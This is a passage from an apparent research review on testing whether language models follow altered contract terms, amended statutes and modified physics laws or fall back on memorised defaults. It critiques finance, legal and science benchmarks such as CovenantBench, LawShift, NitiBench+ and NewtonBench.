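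Options need similar care. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on nine options tasks with standard terms. The models scored 80 to 93 out of 100 for profits, losses and break-even points, but 18 to 53 for sensitivities, which measure how an option's value responds to changes in things like the share price. The models had a pricing tool, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that they gave it the wrong inputs or misread its output.

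Test writers who alter an option should therefore ask for the payoff, which follows directly from the contract. A call option with a $100 strike price pays $30 if the share price is $130 at expiry. If the contract instead uses the share price a week before expiry, when it was $118, the option pays $18 and $30 becomes the default answer. The change adds no steps and needs no pricing model.

### A loan covenant with an altered definition

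Business loans usually come with *covenants*, financial conditions that the borrower must keep meeting. A common one limits debt to a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Suppose a company owes $290 million and its covenant allows debt of up to 3.0 times EBITDA. Its net income is $40 million after deducting $20 million of interest, $10 million of tax, $25 million of depreciation and $5 million of amortization. Adding these back gives an EBITDA of $100 million.

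A lender wants to know whether the company complies and how close it is to the limit:

earnings cushion = 1 − debt / (3 × EBITDA)

debt capacity = 3 × EBITDA − debt

The cushion is the share of its earnings the company could lose before breaching the covenant. The capacity is how much more it could borrow. Suppose the loan agreement defines EBITDA without adding back depreciation.

| | Usual definition | Altered definition |
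|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $100 million | $75 million |
| Debt / EBITDA | 2.90 | 3.87 |
| Status | Complies | In breach |
| Earnings cushion | 3.3% | −28.9% |
| Debt capacity | $10 million | −$65 million |

A model that uses the ordinary meaning of EBITDA wrongly reports $10 million of spare capacity, when the company has to repay $65 million. The altered version needs one fewer addition, so extra difficulty can't explain the mistake. The company is invented, so the model can't be repeating a memorized answer. The likely causes are defaulting to the usual definition and misreading the agreement. Asking the model separately which items the agreement adds back would help distinguish between them.

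The closest existing benchmark, CovenantBench, uses real covenants but does not alter them. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) built it from loan agreements that American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has 143 clauses and 2,527 questions about compliance, earnings cushions and debt capacity. The company figures are not real, because Hall and Eiers adjusted earnings or debt to put each borrower 1% or 5% beyond its limit, or 1%, 5% or 20% inside it. They also included some cases with missing figures.

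The FormaFin paper compares two ways of using a model. A "reader" gets the clause and the figures and answers directly. A "formalizer" translates the clause into a formula, and a *solver*, a program that does exact logic and arithmetic, works out the answers. FormaFin is a method for training small models to do the translation.

| Model | All questions | Compliance | Earnings cushion | Debt capacity |
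|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reader | 64.8% | 86.6% | 34.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, reader | 79.1% | 91.6% | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reader | 85.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reader | 88.8% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained formalizer | 94.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the only leading commercial model among the readers, got 97.0% of the individual questions right.

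Some of the largest drops were unrelated to familiarity. With the same clauses, Llama-3.3-70B answered 94.6% of questions correctly when the borrower was 20% inside its limit, but 52.2% when the borrower was in breach. In breach cases, it usually noticed the breach but gave the correct negative cushion only 27.5% of the time. A tester who changed the figures along with the definition could mistake this weakness for reliance on recall, so the borrower should be in breach in both the original and the variant, or in compliance in both.

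### What the selection of clauses removed

Hall and Eiers started with 12,517 clauses. They set aside some borrowers for training and dropped test clauses that closely resembled training clauses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B then independently translated each remaining clause into a list of its limits, and Hall and Eiers kept only the 143 on which the two models agreed exactly. They don't report how many clauses reached this last check, so it is unclear how many were dropped because the models disagreed.

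Another result from Hall and Eiers suggests that the agreement check removed difficult clauses. They trained two versions of the formalizer separately and compared the formulas each produced. The formalizer scored 98.4% on the 132 clauses where the formulas were equivalent and 38.4% on the other 11. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that requiring agreement favours simpler covenants.

Dropping the clauses on which the two models disagreed is a serious loss for a test of recall. A model might read a clause with unusual wording as if it were standard. If only one of the two models did so, the clause would be dropped, and if both did, it would stay in with the wrong answer. The selection also favours these two models, because they both wrote the answer key and took the test. Lawyers could correct for this by reading a sample of the clauses on which the models disagreed.

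CovenantBench also gives EBITDA as a single figure, so it can't test the altered definition above. Companies and lenders can negotiate what counts as earnings or debt, and a model that reads the limit correctly could still get these definitions wrong.

The solver could help testers design altered contracts. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer for every set of company figures in the benchmark, but the solver showed that 50 of them were not equivalent to the reference. Most of the 50 applied a covenant before its effective date, a situation that none of the test cases covered. A model can therefore pass every question about a clause while misreading it. A tester could give the solver the original and altered versions of a covenant and ask for company figures for which the two versions give different answers. This would avoid items for which the default answer is still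 correct.

### What high exam scores leave open

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels of exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 980 questions from mock exams. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. GPT-4's best scores on the same exams were 80.9% and 69.9%. Gemini 3.0 Pro also scored 92.0% on the written answers at Level III, although another language model marked those.

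Patel and colleagues can't rule out contamination. The questions were recent and behind a paywall, but paraphrases or discussions of them might have reached the training data. Even without contamination, the scores wouldn't show whether a model follows the terms of an unusual contract. The exams test standard financial knowledge, so a model that applies the textbook rule without checking the wording will usually be right. Only 22% of the Level I questions involved a calculation.

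Some of the marks are also debatable. GPT-5 was marked wrong on a question about what the Modigliani–Miller theory of company finance implies when there are no taxes. It chose the statement that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The official answer was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. Both statements are true in the theory, so this error is weak evidence about GPT-5's reasoning.

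Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, came closer to altering exam questions. They removed necessary information from questions in the style of CFA and Chinese accounting exams to see whether models would notice. They report that accuracy consistently fell, but their detailed results are mixed. On the English questions, GPT-5.2 fell from 83.8% to 79.2%, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 78.4% to 89.1%. The original set had 604 questions and the revised set only 457, so the averages don't compare each question with its own variant.

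The scoring may even reward recall. In one original question, a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points, or 0.25 percentage points. The revised question omits this figure and asks for it, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. The text doesn't give enough information to work out the answer, but the key appears to be 25, because a further version replaces that option with "None of the above". A model that remembered the original question would therefore answer the revised one correctly.

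None of these finance tests changes the operative terms of a bond, option, convertible note or tax rule and compares a model's answers before and after the change.

### Forecasts that depend on remembered prices

Developers of AI trading systems often test them on past markets, where lookahead bias can make a system look profitable even if it can't forecast. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published systems for this bias, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023.

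The first test compared the systems' returns in mid-2021 with their returns in late 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in late 2024. Memory is a plausible reason for the drop, but not the only one. Developers tend to publish designs that did well on the data they had, and such designs often do worse on new data even when no language model is involved. Two periods are also too few to rule out luck.

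A recall audit makes memory a more plausible explanation. Three models answered 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. They averaged 85.4% on price questions, with full marks for answers within 1% and half marks within 3%. They averaged 92.9% on questions about how events had affected shares, but these are easier to guess because the wording can suggest the answer. For example, a question that links a controversial takeover to a company's share price suggests that the price fell. The price result is better evidence of memory, though it shows much more accurate recall than Lopez-Lira and colleagues found for individual shares.

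The researchers then altered the systems' inputs by changing or removing news events, replacing price histories with averages or random movements, and editing financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. Li, Zeng and colleagues take this as proof that the systems were mostly reproducing memorized patterns.

That conclusion is too strong. No one knows the right forecast for the altered data, and some of the changes may not have justified a different one. Predictions can also match by chance. If a system predicts "buy" 80% of the time and "sell" and "hold" 10% each, two unrelated predictions will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, so a match rate of 69% would be barely above chance.

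All the altered data also came from before GPT-4o's cutoff. Making the same changes to later data, whose outcomes the model could not remember, would provide a control. If 75% of predictions stayed the same on the earlier data but only 40% did on the later data, memory would explain the difference much better than general insensitivity to the data.

### Hiding the company's identity

Many researchers try to prevent recall by removing names and dates. An early attempt, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" but noted that other details could still reveal the company.

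In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) masked the identities of 300 large Chinese companies in a trading test. The models received only prices and figures calculated from them, so any comment about a company's brand or industry had to come from memory. One model called a share a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more when the real stock codes were visible, but declined to trade in all 25 runs when they were hidden.

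The masking hid the companies and dates well. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the company and date behind 200 sets of masked data. The best model included the right company in its top five guesses only 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

But hiding the names changed the model's explanations more than its returns. When the model could look up market data, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% with both hidden. Recognizing a company evidently didn't help it much. Remembering that a share rose on a particular day would give a model an unfair advantage in a test on past data, but having an opinion of the company, such as "defensive blue-chip", would not.

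Masking can also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 workers, which may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may show careful cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same once the name and number are hidden.

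To measure the loss, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to read companies' calls with investors and estimate the chance that a rating agency would downgrade their debt in the next year. They used 2,488 calls from after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have recalled the outcomes. They hid identities in two ways. The first replaced names, numbers and dates with labels such as "ORG_1". The second used a language model to mask the text, test whether the company was still recognizable, and paraphrase the text if it was.

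| Version of the call | Company still identified | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation of the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name visible | 6.1 points |
| Labels | 66.9% | 4.7 points |
| Masking and paraphrase | 9.0% | 4.9 points |

Both methods made the forecasts less informative, and the masked score added no detectable information beyond the original score. The labels lost the most information and also left the most companies identifiable, at two-thirds. A drop in accuracy after masking therefore does not by itself show that a model was relying on remembered outcomes. Researchers also need to check whether the same drop occurs on data from after the cutoff.

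Background knowledge about a company can improve a forecast, but it shouldn't affect what a contract pays. So a tester can rename the parties to a loan without losing anything relevant, as long as the numbers and defined terms stay intact. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from another document, which keeps the text more natural than replacing them with labels does.

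Another approach leaves the names in place and tries to subtract the memory. In FinCAD, a method from *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), the model processes each decision twice. One prompt contains the financial data. The other contains only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out what the model remembers. The method then combines the scores that the two prompts give to each possible next token:

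adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" scores 1 point higher than "sell" when the model is given the data, but 3 points higher from memory alone. With α = 0.5, the adjusted difference is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the two options score equally. FinCAD increases α when the model is unusually confident about a date compared with other dates for the same company. This is meant to remove the model's memories of specific outcomes without changing its general opinion of the company.

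Li, Wang and Ma tested whether results on past data predicted later performance better after the correction. They ranked 11 models by risk-adjusted returns in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, after the models' training data ended. With the correction, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.779 to 0.846, a modest gain for so few models. The subtraction can weaken a sound conclusion that agrees with the model's memory. Like the main membership inference methods, it also needs token scores that commercial providers don't expose.

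## Statutes, cases and contracts

A bond or a loan covenant produces a single correct number, but the verdict on many legal questions depends on interpretation as well as wording. Legislatures also amend statutes and keep the old versions on record, which provides ready-made variants.

### What invented statutes could not show

An early experiment shows how easily a tester can misread a model's failure on unfamiliar law. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on nine sections of the US tax code and then on statutes they had made up.

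Given only the text of the nine tax sections, GPT-3 named the correct title (a major division of federal law) and section number for eight of them, but it did so for only 13% of 530 sections from across federal law. When asked to recite those 530 sections, it got none exactly right. With its best prompt, which included the relevant tax section, it correctly answered 71 of 100 questions that each had two possible answers. With the same prompt but without the section, it answered 38 correctly.

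A program wrote the invented statutes by combining definitions of nonsense words. In one statute, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Section 1001(b) lists what counts as a soultratessly, and section 1001(c) lists what counts as a parkinse, including any "portle". Alexis is a portle, so section 1001(b) doesn't apply to her, but GPT-3 answered that it did. On statutes of this size, the simplest in the test, GPT-3 scored 78%, and guessing would give 50%.

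Two further results count against the conclusion that GPT-3 had relied on remembered law and couldn't answer without it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues rewrote the same definitions as plain numbered sentences, and GPT-3 scored 79%. They also put two worked examples before the question, and it scored 100%. The examples concerned a different part of the statute, so they couldn't have revealed the answer. GPT-3 could evidently follow the definitions once it had seen what kind of answer was required.

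The errors also look more like a misunderstanding than a lack of legal knowledge. In 97% of the 2,272 errors on the invented words, the model applied a provision that didn't apply. Scores ranged from 52% to 77% depending on how the question was worded. The task itself was still somewhat difficult, since GPT-3 scored only 81% on the largest statutes even with worked examples.

There is no real rule about rolangs, so an error about them can't come from recalling one. The same is true of errors about the corvane or the archive rules in NormWorlds-CF. To show that memory caused the errors, the researchers would have had to alter a tax section that GPT-3 knew and add a matched control.

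### Amended statutes

When a legislature amends a statute, it makes the kind of rule change a tester would otherwise have to invent. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) used revisions of this kind to test systems that predict verdicts in Chinese criminal cases. They divided each article of law into six parts: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, the objective conditions, the state of mind and the sentence. Their 31 types of revision widened or narrowed the scope, added or removed a condition, or changed the sentence.

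Courts may not yet have ruled under a newly revised article of law, so there may be no verdict to check a model's prediction against. Han and colleagues instead specified how each prediction should respond to the revision, an approach software engineers call metamorphic testing. Suppose an article sets a prison term of up to three years for officials who knowingly accept gifts worth more than $1,000. If the article is extended to officials' spouses, the predicted verdict for a spouse who knowingly accepted such a gift should change from acquittal to conviction, while the prediction for an official who did so should stay a conviction.

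The five systems tested ranged from older neural networks to large language models. They did reliably well when a revision should not have changed the outcome, but struggled when it should have. A system that ignored every revision would produce the same pattern, because it would pass all the items where the outcome stayed the same. The language models adapted better only when the revision changed the criminal sentence. Such a revision is close to a value change, since a model can copy the new number without reconsidering who is guilty.

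It is less clear how often the systems kept to the old rule. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, describe them as defaulting to outdated legal concepts from their training data. This is plausible, but any answer other than the expected one counted as a failure, so some failures may have been mistakes other than applying the old rule. All the systems also did worse when a revision was implicit in the wording than when it was explicit. Han and colleagues suspect that the systems were matching keywords, although implicit wording is also harder to interpret.

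A single average would hide the difference between the two kinds of item. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, therefore score them separately. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to a case *x*, and τ(*x*) is the altered case, then

invariance = share of irrelevant changes for which *f*(τ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

alignment = share of relevant changes for which *f*(τ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)

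A model that ignores every change scores 100% on invariance and 0% on alignment. A model can also raise its alignment score by switching to a different wrong answer, so a tester should check whether the new answer is correct. Most of the paper's changes are to the facts of a case, but the two scores work equally well for altered provisions.

**Old and new versions of the same section.** Real amendments let researchers compare a model's answers under two genuine versions of a law. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 open-weight models questions from Thai court decisions, along with either the text in force when the court ruled or the current text. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim because the section did not then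 list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. In the published example, the same model answers "no" when given the old text and "yes" when given the new one.

Language models marked the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Giving the tested models the current text instead of the old one lowered their scores by an average of 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule. Scores did not fall on the 331 questions where it had changed only the wording, which shows that swapping the texts does no harm by itself. The difference is good evidence that the tested models used the text they received, since a model answering from memory would give the same answer whichever version it read.

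The loss of 0.45 points doesn't show what share of answers followed the old or new rule, because the scale also gives marks for reasoning and an amendment to a section need not change the outcome of every case under it. The result also may not carry over to law that models know well. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law without a search tool, so many of the models may have had little memory of the original law to overcome, as with an invented statute.

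Amendments can also make a test's answer key wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai decisions cited law that has since changed. A tester who pairs an original question from an old case with today's statute may accidentally create a variant. Checking the section numbers a model cites won't reveal this, because a section usually keeps its number when its content changes.

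**Ignorance and recall.** A model that gives an outdated answer may also simply not know about an amendment. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, asked models about German statutes. When the questions concerned law from after their training data ended, the models did very badly from memory and much better when given relevant legal text. An outdated answer is therefore much better evidence of recall if the new text was in the prompt. Web search helped less consistently than supplying the text, and it pulled models towards recent law even when the question was about an earlier date.

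**Changes in environmental law.** A benchmark's overall score may be a poor measure of how a model handles changed law. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,521 questions built from real environmental enforcement cases. Legal-change analysis is one of its 14 tasks and belongs to the stage after an inspection, along with deciding penalties. The main score averages the tasks within each of three stages and then averages the stages. If a stage has five tasks, each contributes a fifteenth of the total, so a model that failed every legal-change question would lose at most about 7 points out of 100. A tester needs the separate score for legal-change analysis and the number of wrong answers that match the former provision.

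### Case names and cited authorities

Court opinions are public and widely copied, so a model may remember both a particular case and the law it applied. The benchmark CaseHOLD uses passages from American opinions that cite an earlier case. It hides the short summary of what the earlier court held, and the model chooses among five summaries.

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o was recognizing the cases by having another model replace their names, dates, page numbers and courts with plausible fakes. GPT-4o's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Since the score fell so little, the changes in the other 12% must mostly have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

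This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on case names, but it does not rule out other kinds of memory. The replacements typically changed about a tenth of the passage and none of the five summaries, so a model that had memorized the surrounding argument could still have matched it to the right summary. Arvin accepts that the test is not conclusive.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, made a similar change to CaseHOLD but drew a different lesson from it. They replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe", and the open-weight models they tested changed their answers between 0% and 21.7% of the time. They were testing whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it cites, so they count a low figure as a sign of weak dependence. They acknowledge that the name may be redundant, which seems the better explanation. The passage still describes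 the legal issue and the correct summary hasn't changed, so a careful reader should keep the same answer.

Their other experiments changed the authority that decides the question. For the European Convention on Human Rights, they kept the facts of a case the same and asked first about Article 8, which protects private and family life, then about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Whether a model should change its verdict depends on the facts.

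| Illustrative facts | Article 8 | Article 3 | Correct response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison staff read an inmate's medical letters | Violated | Not violated | Change the verdict |
| Staff beat an inmate and read the letters | Violated | Violated | Keep it |
| Staff treat an inmate lawfully | Not violated | Not violated | Keep it |

In the last two rows, a model that ignores the article gives the same pair of verdicts as one that applies both articles correctly. Only facts like those in the first row distinguish the two models, so a low rate of changed verdicts across all cases might mean only that most cases had the same correct answer under both articles.

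The results for confidentiality agreements show that the overall rate of changed verdicts can mislead. Sadhu and colleagues tested each model on 30 agreements, swapping one confidentiality obligation for another. The swap changed the correct answer in only 12 of them, so a perfect model would change 40% of its verdicts. The models changed 43.3% to 50.0%, which makes them look more responsive than a perfect model. But on the 12 agreements that required a change, they changed only 50.0% to 66.7% of their verdicts. If they answered every question, they must also have changed about five to nine of the 18 verdicts that should have stayed the same.

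Some of those unwanted changes may be ordinary instability. In the tests of Articles 8 and 3, rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts across five models, while changing the article changed 31.0% to 58.6%. So the models responded to the article, but the study had at most 30 cases per comparison, too few to establish which model did so best.

These swaps don't yet test whether a model is recalling the law or following the text it is given. If a question only names Article 3, the model has to remember what that article prohibits. An altered-instrument test would keep the name "Article 8" but supply a version that protects something else, and would use facts that lead to different verdicts under the real and altered versions.

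### Predicting a missing contract clause

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in a contract and asked people and models to work out what it provided. They were studying how courts should fill gaps, but the experiment also shows how much models rely on what contracts usually contain. They began with three real agreements: one between a rapper and a talent agency, one between an injured worker and a law firm, and one for the supply of plastic bottles.

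In the rapper's agreement, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The multiple-choice question, which had four options, was whether the agency would still get paid if the rapper cancelled after a fall. Across the three agreements, ordinary people chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers almost 60%. Six models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

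Arbel and Hoffman then changed what the models saw.

| Material given to the models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original contract with one clause hidden | 88% |
| Contract redrafted to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the title of the contract | 68% |

The 68% is an average of very different results. Without the contract, the models did as well as they did with it on the law firm and bottle agreements, but little better than guessing on the rapper's. For the law firm and bottle agreements, a correct answer is therefore no evidence that a model used the contract.

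The 60% for redrafted contracts is harder to interpret because Arbel and Hoffman describe it in two ways. They kept the questions and answer options the same, and they report that the predictions changed with the text, which suggests that they still counted the original answer as correct. In that case, 60% of the answers stayed with the original. But they also use 60% as an estimate of accuracy for contracts that depart from the usual pattern, which suggests that they counted the reversed answer as correct. In that case, 40% of the answers failed to follow the redraft. On either reading, many answers didn't follow it, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate".

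That persistence is less of a fault here than it would be if the clause were visible. No one signed the redrafted contracts, so there is no real hidden clause to recover. When the decisive term is missing, it is sensible to rely partly on what such contracts normally provide.

**New filings.** To see whether the results held more widely, Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of 119 contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator, mostly in 2026. The models averaged 87%. Nearly all of the contracts were newer than the training data of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both models did as well on these newer contracts as on the full set. This rules out memory of the contracts themselves, but a new promissory note can still contain the same terms as thousands of old ones.

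When the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, the models were right 93.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% when it went against the default. All six models missed the same five clauses, every one of which reversed a convention. For example, one licence let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking. A language model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 34-point gap is large. The models weren't just reciting standard terms, because they got 59.8% of the unusual clauses right, where the standard term would nearly always have been wrong.

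To test whether the models were exploiting the multiple-choice format, researchers used another set of 145 new filings and asked a yes-or-no question about who should win each dispute. On the hardest disputes, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, while guessing would give 50%. The descriptions of these disputes had led the models to the wrong side, and the contract only corrected that tendency.

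Arbel and Hoffman also chose the hard disputes after the fact, classing a dispute as hard for one model if the other two mostly got it wrong without the contract. When they tried to predict in advance which disputes would be hard, one attempt worked and another didn't, with no reliable gain overall. They also asked the models to write the missing clause. GPT-5.6 judged 53% of the attempts correct without the contract and 61% with it. These figures suggest that the text adds something to what models already expect, but less than the 88% might imply.

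Lawyers had the same problem with the bottle agreement. The manufacturer had made extra bottles based on the buyer's forecast, and the hidden clause required the buyer to pay for them. Lawyers did worse on this question than people without legal training. Most of those who got it wrong assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract.

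### When a lawyer should resist the text

There can be good legal reasons to resist an unusual clause, so a test that counts every departure from the text as recall will penalize sound legal judgment. In mathematics, by contrast, a model is wrong if it keeps using the old rule after the problem has changed it.

Custom is one such reason. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods and other commercial transactions, lets courts read a contract in light of trade usage and the parties' past dealings. Arbel and Hoffman point out that past dealings "may supplement or qualify the terms of the agreement". If the bottle contract required payment for "orders" and the industry treated forecasts as orders, a lawyer would be right to consider that custom.

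But the same section of the Code makes express terms prevail over custom when the two can't reasonably be reconciled. If the contract requires payment only for signed purchase orders, the industry's treatment of forecasts doesn't matter. This is the best argument for holding a model to the text. Parties write unusual terms because they don't want the usual ones, and a reader who restores the custom takes away what one of them bargained for. As with the altered convertible note, a tester can avoid much of the dispute by making clear that the parties meant the unusual term.

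Some clauses are clear but unenforceable. American courts, for example, generally refuse to enforce a charge for breach of contract that is far out of proportion to the loss. If a lease imposes a $20,000 fee for paying the rent a day late, the tester should ask separately what fee the clause imposes and whether a court would enforce it. A model that answers "$20,000" to the first question and "probably not" to the second has correctly read the clause and recalled the law.

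With statutes, the usual worry is that the text is wrong. A lawyer who receives a misquoted tax section should object to it, and some researchers score models on that basis. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered dates, scope and the relationships between provisions in European Union legal texts. The prompt allowed models to discount anything that seemed misleading, and the researchers counted it as an error when a model followed the altered text to a wrong conclusion. They found that models trusted false but authoritative-looking text too much, and that larger models did so more.

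A model that always followed the supplied text would do badly on that test and perfectly on an altered-statute test. Both tests can be fair because their instructions differ, but neither score shows how a model would behave without instructions. After a model answers under an instruction like OpenExempt's, the tester can ask whether the text matches the actual law. A model that applies the altered exemption and then reports that the real one is different can both follow the supplied text and recognise the change.

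Judges also have discretion in applying a correctly quoted statute. *JusticeAxis* (2026) gives three reference judgments for each case: the court's own, one that applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that argues from unsupported legal grounds. It measures which of these a model's judgment is closest to. This suits questions of discretion better than a single answer key, because it doesn't assume that literal application is always correct or that every departure from it is a mistake.

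A model's explanation can help distinguish legal judgment from recall, but it isn't enough on its own. Sadhu and colleagues found that models usually named the correct authority even when their verdicts did not reliably depend on it. Similarly, a model could recall the usual fee and then justify it by mentioning the rule against penalties.

A more informative test compares an unusual term that courts would enforce with one that they wouldn't. Suppose the standard lease in a city charges a late fee of 5% of the rent, or $100 on a rent of $2,000. The tester writes one lease with a fee of $160 and another with a fee of $20,000, and asks the model what the landlord can recover.

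| Late fee in the lease | Model applies the usual fee | Model follows the text literally | Model follows the text and the law on penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (standard) | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $160 | $100 | $160 | $160 |
| $20,000 | $100 | $20,000 | Only what a court would allow |

The $160 fee reveals recall, since there is no good legal reason to replace it with $100. The $20,000 fee tests legal knowledge, so a tester who wants to measure only whether models follow the text should leave it out. Before the test, several lawyers should agree that a court would enforce the $160 fee, because some places limit late fees by statute. If the limit were 5%, the correct answer for that lease would be $100.

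## Scientific laws with changed terms

A contract can set almost any price, but a physical law must have the same units on both sides, so a tester who changes a law usually has to change the units of its constant too.

### Altering gravity

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses at a distance *r*:

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

The constant *G* has units of N·m²/kg², so the square metres in *G* cancel those in *r*², leaving newtons. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, replaced *r*² with *r*<sup>1.5</sup>. To keep the result in newtons, the new constant *G*′ needs units of N·m<sup>1.5</sup>/kg²:

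*F* = *G*′ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>1.5</sup>

Suppose two bodies attract each other with a force of 100 newtons, and the distance between them doubles. Under the altered law, the force falls by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup> = 2.83, to 35.4 newtons. Under the real law, it falls by a factor of 2² = 4, to 25 newtons, which is the default answer for a model that recalls the real law.

A tester who asks how the force changes doesn't have to choose a value for *G*′. If the tester keeps the familiar number and changes only its units, the two laws give the same force at one metre, so a question about that distance has the same answer under both. At 100 metres, the altered force is ten times the real one.

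A new constant can't make the units consistent in every altered law, though. Zheng and colleagues describe all their altered laws as consistent in their units, but one version of Fourier's law of heat conduction adds an area to a temperature difference. Multiplying that sum by a constant doesn't help, because square metres can't meaningfully be added to degrees. A computer can still calculate a result, but a model that objects to the formula is applying the physics correctly.

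### Applying a law or discovering it

A model that reads the altered law and still answers 25 newtons has probably ignored the text. If the prompt leaves out the law, the model has to infer it from measurements. An inverse-square answer is then weaker evidence of recall, because it could also come from measuring at poorly chosen distances.

Most published tests of altered laws, including SciLaws-Bench, hide the law from the model. ENGTRACE states its conditions but uses standard formulas. The evidence is therefore mainly about whether models can discover an altered law, rather than apply one they are given.

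Zhang (2026) combined the two tasks in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Each model read 10 to 12 descriptions of events in an imaginary world, written in everyday language without modern physics terms. It inferred the rules, rewrote them precisely, used them to predict what would happen in new situations, and checked its work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a new session, and only the model's written answers carried over.

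In the first world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. With a constant of 1 per second to balance the units, a steady push of 6 newtons moves a 2 kg cart at 3 metres per second, and the cart stops when the push ends. Under Newton's laws, without friction, the cart would speed up during the push and keep moving afterwards. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and models' training data will have included criticism of it. The third, Decay World, has invented rules for four areas of physics.

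Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in the second and none of 15 in the third. A run passed only if the model succeeded at every required stage, so the pass rates don't measure how often models got individual predictions wrong.

In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to ordinary physics. A test of direction alone can miss this error, because gravity weakens with distance whether the exponent is 2 or 1.5. Only the size of the change shows which law the model used.

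The models were also unreliable at reviewing their own work. When an earlier stage contained an error, they reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

However, the models made their predictions from rules they had written themselves, so some wrong ratios could come from inferring the wrong rule rather than failing to follow the right one. A tester could separate these causes by also giving the models the correct rules at the prediction stage.

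### Recovering a hidden equation

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tests whether models can find an equation that fits a table of data. One of its two sets, LSR-Transform, has 111 problems that rearrange well-known physics equations. For example, a problem might ask for distance in terms of force:

*r* = √(*G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *F*)

Writing a scientific law in a less common form does not change the law. Zheng and colleagues object that a model that remembers Newton's law can rearrange it without using the data.

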